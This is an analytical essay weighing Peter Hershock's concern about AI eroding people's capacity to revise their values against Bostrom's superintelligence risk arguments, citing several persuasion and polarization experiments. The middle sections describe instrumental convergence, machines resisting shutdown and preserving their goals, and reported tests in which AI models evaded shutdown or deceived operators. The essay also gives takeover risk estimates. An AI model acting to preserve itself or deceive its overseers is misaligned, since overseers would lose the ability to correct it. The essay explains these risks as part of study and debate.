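A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that AI can settle decisions for people. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical choices, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, 77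 percent repeated the agent's talking points when they justified their choices, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and choosing a statistical method is not a moral choice. But the specialists were often wrong about why they had decided as they did, and people who misjudge where their decisions come from will have trouble revising them. The result also differs from Hershock's account, in which machines capture attention first and then intention. The specialists deferred to the agent while working on a demanding task, with no feed to distract them. If that is typical, protecting attention would not be enough to protect agency.

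### Opinions, hostility and values

Sharma and colleagues use "value" to mean a deeper principle that guides a person across many situations, whereas an opinion is a view on a particular question. Someone who cares about the poor might turn against a minimum wage after reading that it reduces employment, then support it again after reading a better study, without any change in the underlying value. Most experiments on persuasion measure opinions, which are easier to ask about and quicker to change.

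The most relevant of these experiments found that covert persuasion by a chatbot had very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

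AI can be very persuasive in open debate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat even champion debaters. But people in an open debate know that someone is trying to change their minds and can argue back or leave. Hershock is concerned with influence that nobody notices, and that kind achieved almost nothing in this experiment.

Hershock could fairly reply that Velez and colleagues tested the wrong kind of influence. Their chatbot pushed against what people already believed, whereas he expects AI to reinforce people's existing values until they stop questioning them. An experiment could test this by giving people a chatbot that agrees with them for eight weeks, then measuring how well they handle a serious challenge to their views. Covert influence might also work better on subjects that come up every day than on an economic policy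 that some participants may hardly have mentioned.

Belief can also recover, as attention did. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated it as more informative and trusted AI more when it argued for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. However, the researchers supplied those corrections, and people who like and trust the source that misled them may not look for corrections themselves.

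An experiment on X provides the best support for Hershock's claim that machines amplify conflicts among human values. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. For a week, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes lower in some people's feeds and added such posts to others', while control groups saw their usual feeds. Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

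A change of two degrees is small, and the margins of error nearly reach zero. But Piccardi and colleagues equate it with about three years of growth in hostility between American parties, and three-quarters of participants noticed no difference in their experience of X. So a ranking system can make people dislike their opponents more without their realising it. It can also reduce that dislike, and the researchers found no significant change in how long people stayed or how often they liked and reposted. A platform might therefore be able to calm its users at little cost, which weakens Hershock's case that the business model prevents this. Dislike of the other party is also not a value, though it probably makes people less willing to listen to anyone who might change their values.

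Hershock's argument rests partly on the claim that phones affect attention, which has good experimental support, although the effect is modest and at least partly reversible. There is also real evidence that people let AI make decisions for them and don't always notice, mostly from one small trial and a large set of conversations. Very little evidence supports the claim that AI changes or freezes people's values. None of these studies measures a society's capacity to revise its values, which is what would collapse in an ethical singularity. The Gallup survey offers only a hint about that capacity, since many young adults evidently can still judge the technology while they go on using it. *Good luck banning AI*, from The Up and Up, reports that 74 percent of the young adults surveyed had used a chatbot in the past month and 79 percent worried that AI makes people lazier.

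## How his view compares with Bostrom's

Hershock and Bostrom both think AI could ruin humanity's future, but they fear almost opposite kinds of AI. Hershock himself draws two of the contrasts, one between a technological and an ethical singularity, and the other between AI that departs from human values and AI that amplifies the conflicts among them. The rest of this comparison is a reconstruction, because Hershock cites *Superintelligence* only once in the working paper and does not discuss its arguments.

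### Bostrom's case for putting superintelligence first

The first of Bostrom's two premises about machines is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit on the final goals it could have (Bostrom, 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He accepts that there may be moral truths, but thinks a machine could be good at achieving its goals without caring about them. For example, a superintelligence could value nothing except calculating the digits of pi, and he thinks such a machine would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

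The other premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A machine that calculates pi will calculate more digits if it keeps running, keeps its goal and acquires more computers. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off and to take resources that people need, even without any ill will toward them. A modest goal may not prevent this. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them. Bostrom adds that the machine must be intelligent enough to see these reasons, that its goal must extend into the future, and that rivals of similar power could change its calculations.

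These premises suggest that superintelligence is dangerous, but Bostrom needs a further premise, the size of the future, to make it the first priority. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in technological progress to cut existential risk by one percentage point, because the future could last a billion years or more, and one percent of that is at least ten million. He later condensed this into a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

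Bostrom's recent work has a different emphasis. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a 2025 working paper, proposes that companies develop AGI under government rules, with shares open to investors around the world. Hershock traces much of the danger to what investors want from AI, so he would probably expect wider share ownership to increase the number of people contributing to it.

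In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. In more elaborate versions that allow for safety research, the best delay is usually a few years at most. Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then perhaps pause before deploying it fully.

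In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads this as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left the question of how to minimise existential risk for future work "which might never get done", and he has not withdrawn the older argument.

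### Risk and the people who face it

Hershock thinks a risk exists only in relation to someone. In the working paper, he writes that submerged rocks become a risk when a person thinks of diving, and that the risk differs for skilled and novice divers. He grants that analysts can multiply the probability of a harm by its severity, but thinks this only makes risks look objective and that every assessment depends on somebody's values.

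Expected-value calculation can handle the diving example, since an analyst would give the novice a higher probability of injury. Values matter more in deciding what counts as a loss and whose losses to include, and Bostrom's own papers support Hershock on this point. Bostrom can justify a delay of millions of years when he counts everyone who might ever live, but he seldom recommends more than a few years when he counts only people now alive. He also finds that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. One advantage of his method is that readers can see and change these choices.

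They can use it to see how little the 2026 model would register Hershock's fear. Bostrom's general formula includes weights for the quality of life before and after AGI, *q*₀ and *q*₁, and launching is worthwhile on this measure when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ / *q*₁) × (40 / 1,400).

If life after AGI were only half as good, say because people could no longer direct their own lives, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97 percent to 94 percent, because the extra centuries of life would outweigh the loss. Hershock could object that no number of years makes up for losing the ability to ask whether one is living well. Someone also has to decide how good such a life would be, and people who had lost that ability might rate their own lives very highly.

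That possibility is a problem for Hershock too. If risks exist only for people with the relevant concerns, the ethical singularity would stop being a risk once nobody cared about revising their values. To keep calling it a risk, he has to judge it by the values people hold now, as Bostrom can do with extinction. Hershock also compares the size of dangers when he calls one the greatest threat to humanity, so his objection to expected value is mostly about what goes into the calculation.

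### Wrong goals and conflicting goals

Unlike Bostrom's pi machine, which operates without regard to what people want, the machine that worries Hershock gives people what they want, even when their wants conflict. His essay for the Future of Life Institute describes AI as "a wish-fulfilling mirror". A simple example of the "alignment predicament" is two neighbouring countries that each ask an AI system how to be safer and are each told to get more weapons. Both systems have done what their users asked, but following the advice puts both countries in more danger.

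For superintelligence, the two fears mostly concern different outcomes. If engineers fail to give the machine the goals they intend, conflicts among human values will matter much less, because it will pursue other goals. If they succeed, those conflicts may determine what it does. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) compared arguing about what a friendly AI should do to "planning the Victory Party After The Revolution", since the designer's intentions are irrelevant until someone can make the machine follow them. Hershock can answer that existing systems already follow instructions well enough to amplify conflicts. That answer holds for feeds and assistants, but it doesn't show that anyone could control a superintelligence.

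Yudkowsky proposed that, after the victory, the AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. Bostrom discusses this proposal at some length in *Superintelligence*. In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful AI would recognise that Fred really wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, giving as his reason that Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, which Fred considers no excuse for killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified. It therefore does not count the killing among his wishes.

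Where people disagree, the AI would act only as far as their extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled preference among 10 percent of humanity could counter a weak, confused one among 60 percent, so this is not a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would leave options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. If their wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, it would have to stop safely instead of guessing.

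Hershock does not discuss Yudkowsky's proposal in the working paper or the 2025 essay. In a 2022 conversation with Richard, he preferred an ethical ecosystem to "a common global ethics", which seems to count against the proposal. But the proposal partly fits that preference, because it specifies a procedure instead of a moral code and considers how people would develop together. Yudkowsky also distinguishes "human", what we are, from "humane", what we wish we were, much as Hershock does in the title of his keynote. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for the wishes of someone who would not want a banana after getting one but would complain about not getting one. Such wishes resemble craving as Hershock describes it, and the AI would be slow to act on them.

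The two still disagree. If Hershock is right that people can resolve a predicament only by changing their own commitments, a machine can't do it for them. Two feuding brothers haven't forgiven each other just because an AI correctly predicts that they would after ten years. A single system would also have to weigh how strongly people want something against how many want it, and Hershock would surely ask who chose the weights.

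The extrapolation must also start from people as they are. Yudkowsky relies on their wish to be better, which might show up even in someone who rarely acts on it. If constant gratification weakens that wish, as Hershock fears, the AI will have less to extrapolate from, and the damage he expects from current technology could undermine one proposed remedy for the dangers of future technology.

### Self-preservation without fear

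As Hershock sees it, a machine with nothing at stake won't avoid risks of its own accord until it can generate its own values.

Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to feel fear or generate its own values. He points out that people fill in their tax returns because failing to do so would interfere with their other plans, not because of an inner drive. A machine could similarly avoid being switched off because that would interfere with its goal, even if its programmers had supplied the goal. In safety tests since 2024, some AI models have evaded shutdown or deceived their operators when that helped them pursue a goal, though mostly in staged scenarios.

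Hershock therefore seems wrong about what a machine needs before it will protect itself. But he is right that a machine won't take care to avoid harming people unless its makers find a way to make it do so. Bostrom agrees, since he thinks a machine can be intelligent without being benevolent. The two men's points are more worrying together than separately, because a machine could protect itself well and still have no concern for anyone else's safety.

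Bostrom's list of useful intermediate goals also includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, which bears directly on the ethical singularity. An agent has a reason to do this because it will usually achieve more of what it wants now if it still wants the same things later. People are less strict about this, and Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child while expecting the decision to change their values. If a superintelligence protected its final goals and gained control of the world, it could permanently impose one set of values. Humanity would then be unable to correct its course, even if everyone's attention were completely free.

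### Whether "sooner" means "more pressing"

Hershock's case for attending to human values first relies heavily on timing, and recent forecasts of AGI have put his order of events in doubt. Even if the order were right, a problem wouldn't deserve attention first just because it is nearer. If a town faces a small flood next spring and a dam failure in fifteen years, and a new dam takes fifteen years to build, the town has to start building now. Hershock partly accepted this at Harvard when he asked for some early precautions.

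He could make a better argument, which is that the nearer danger makes the later one more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI takeover is 10 percent in societies that can correct their course and 30 percent in societies that can't. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance of losing that ability first. The total risk is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

If better protection of attention and debate cut the chance of losing the ability to 25 percent, the total would be

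0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%.

A quarter of the takeover risk would disappear without any change to the machines, so Hershock's work could matter even to someone who cares only about takeover. The example doesn't show that his work should come first, because technical work that halved both takeover risks would bring the original total down to 10 percent.

The benefit comes entirely from the gap between 10 and 30 percent. There is some reason to expect a gap, because a public that can still examine its aims might reject a dangerous product or demand a pause in development. But if a takeover took only days, an alert society might do no better than a distracted one. Nobody has measured this gap, and Hershock does not make the argument himself.

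In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". If so, it might help people notice conflicts they had stopped seeing. Hershock would dispute that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, because he treats it as something people must practise. But people who practise an art often benefit from a good teacher, so he has no obvious reason to refuse all such help.

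### Where the two dangers overlap

If the ethical singularity were irreversible, it could count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives a permanent global totalitarian regime as an example of such a catastrophe without extinction. People who could never revise their values might be just as stuck, even if nobody coerced them. To qualify, the loss would also have to be drastic. If humanity's values had become fixed in 1800, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. Today's moral blind spots may be as serious, although people are badly placed to judge their own.

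The evidence so far points to partial and often reversible losses, which maxipok would largely ignore. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against maxipok for this kind of reason. It divides the value of an action *x*, compared with a baseline *b* in which one wastes the opportunity, into two parts:

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

An action can change the expected value of the future by changing *P*, the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, or *K*, the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. In the article's example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would make the future 5 percent worse by reducing moral diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If a future without that government is worth 100, the lower risk adds 1 and the worse future subtracts 5. Under maxipok, the government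 is still the better choice, despite the net loss of 4.

This lets Hershock argue on Bostrom's terms without proving a total collapse. A modest but lasting decline in people's ability to revise their values could outweigh a small reduction in extinction risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* also recommends widespread moral reflection before any values or institutions become permanent, which is close to what Hershock wants. He would still have to show that the decline would last, and he doesn't do so in his account of attention.

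In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) offer a stronger reason to expect permanence. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that contribution, people could gradually lose their influence without any machine seizing power. They could see exactly what was happening and still lack the leverage to stop it or win their influence back. The Buddhism & AI Initiative also uses the phrase "gradual disempowerment" and warns of "karmic lock-in", but it emphasises the capture of attention.

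The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh allows for both kinds of danger in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms from AI weaken a society until a shock brings it down. Hershock's argument fits the second type best. But a population that can no longer correct its course is also poorly prepared for a decisive catastrophe, so work on one danger need not detract from work on the other.

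Some critics of Bostrom's approach say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

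Hershock has called concern about superintelligence "undoubtedly prudent", so he doesn't need the distraction argument. In the working paper, he criticizes official ethics guidelines that acknowledge existential risk and promise alignment with human values, but don't specify which values or what to do when they conflict. Hoes and Gilardi measured individuals' worries shortly after they read headlines, so their results can't show how the committees that write such guidelines divide their time.
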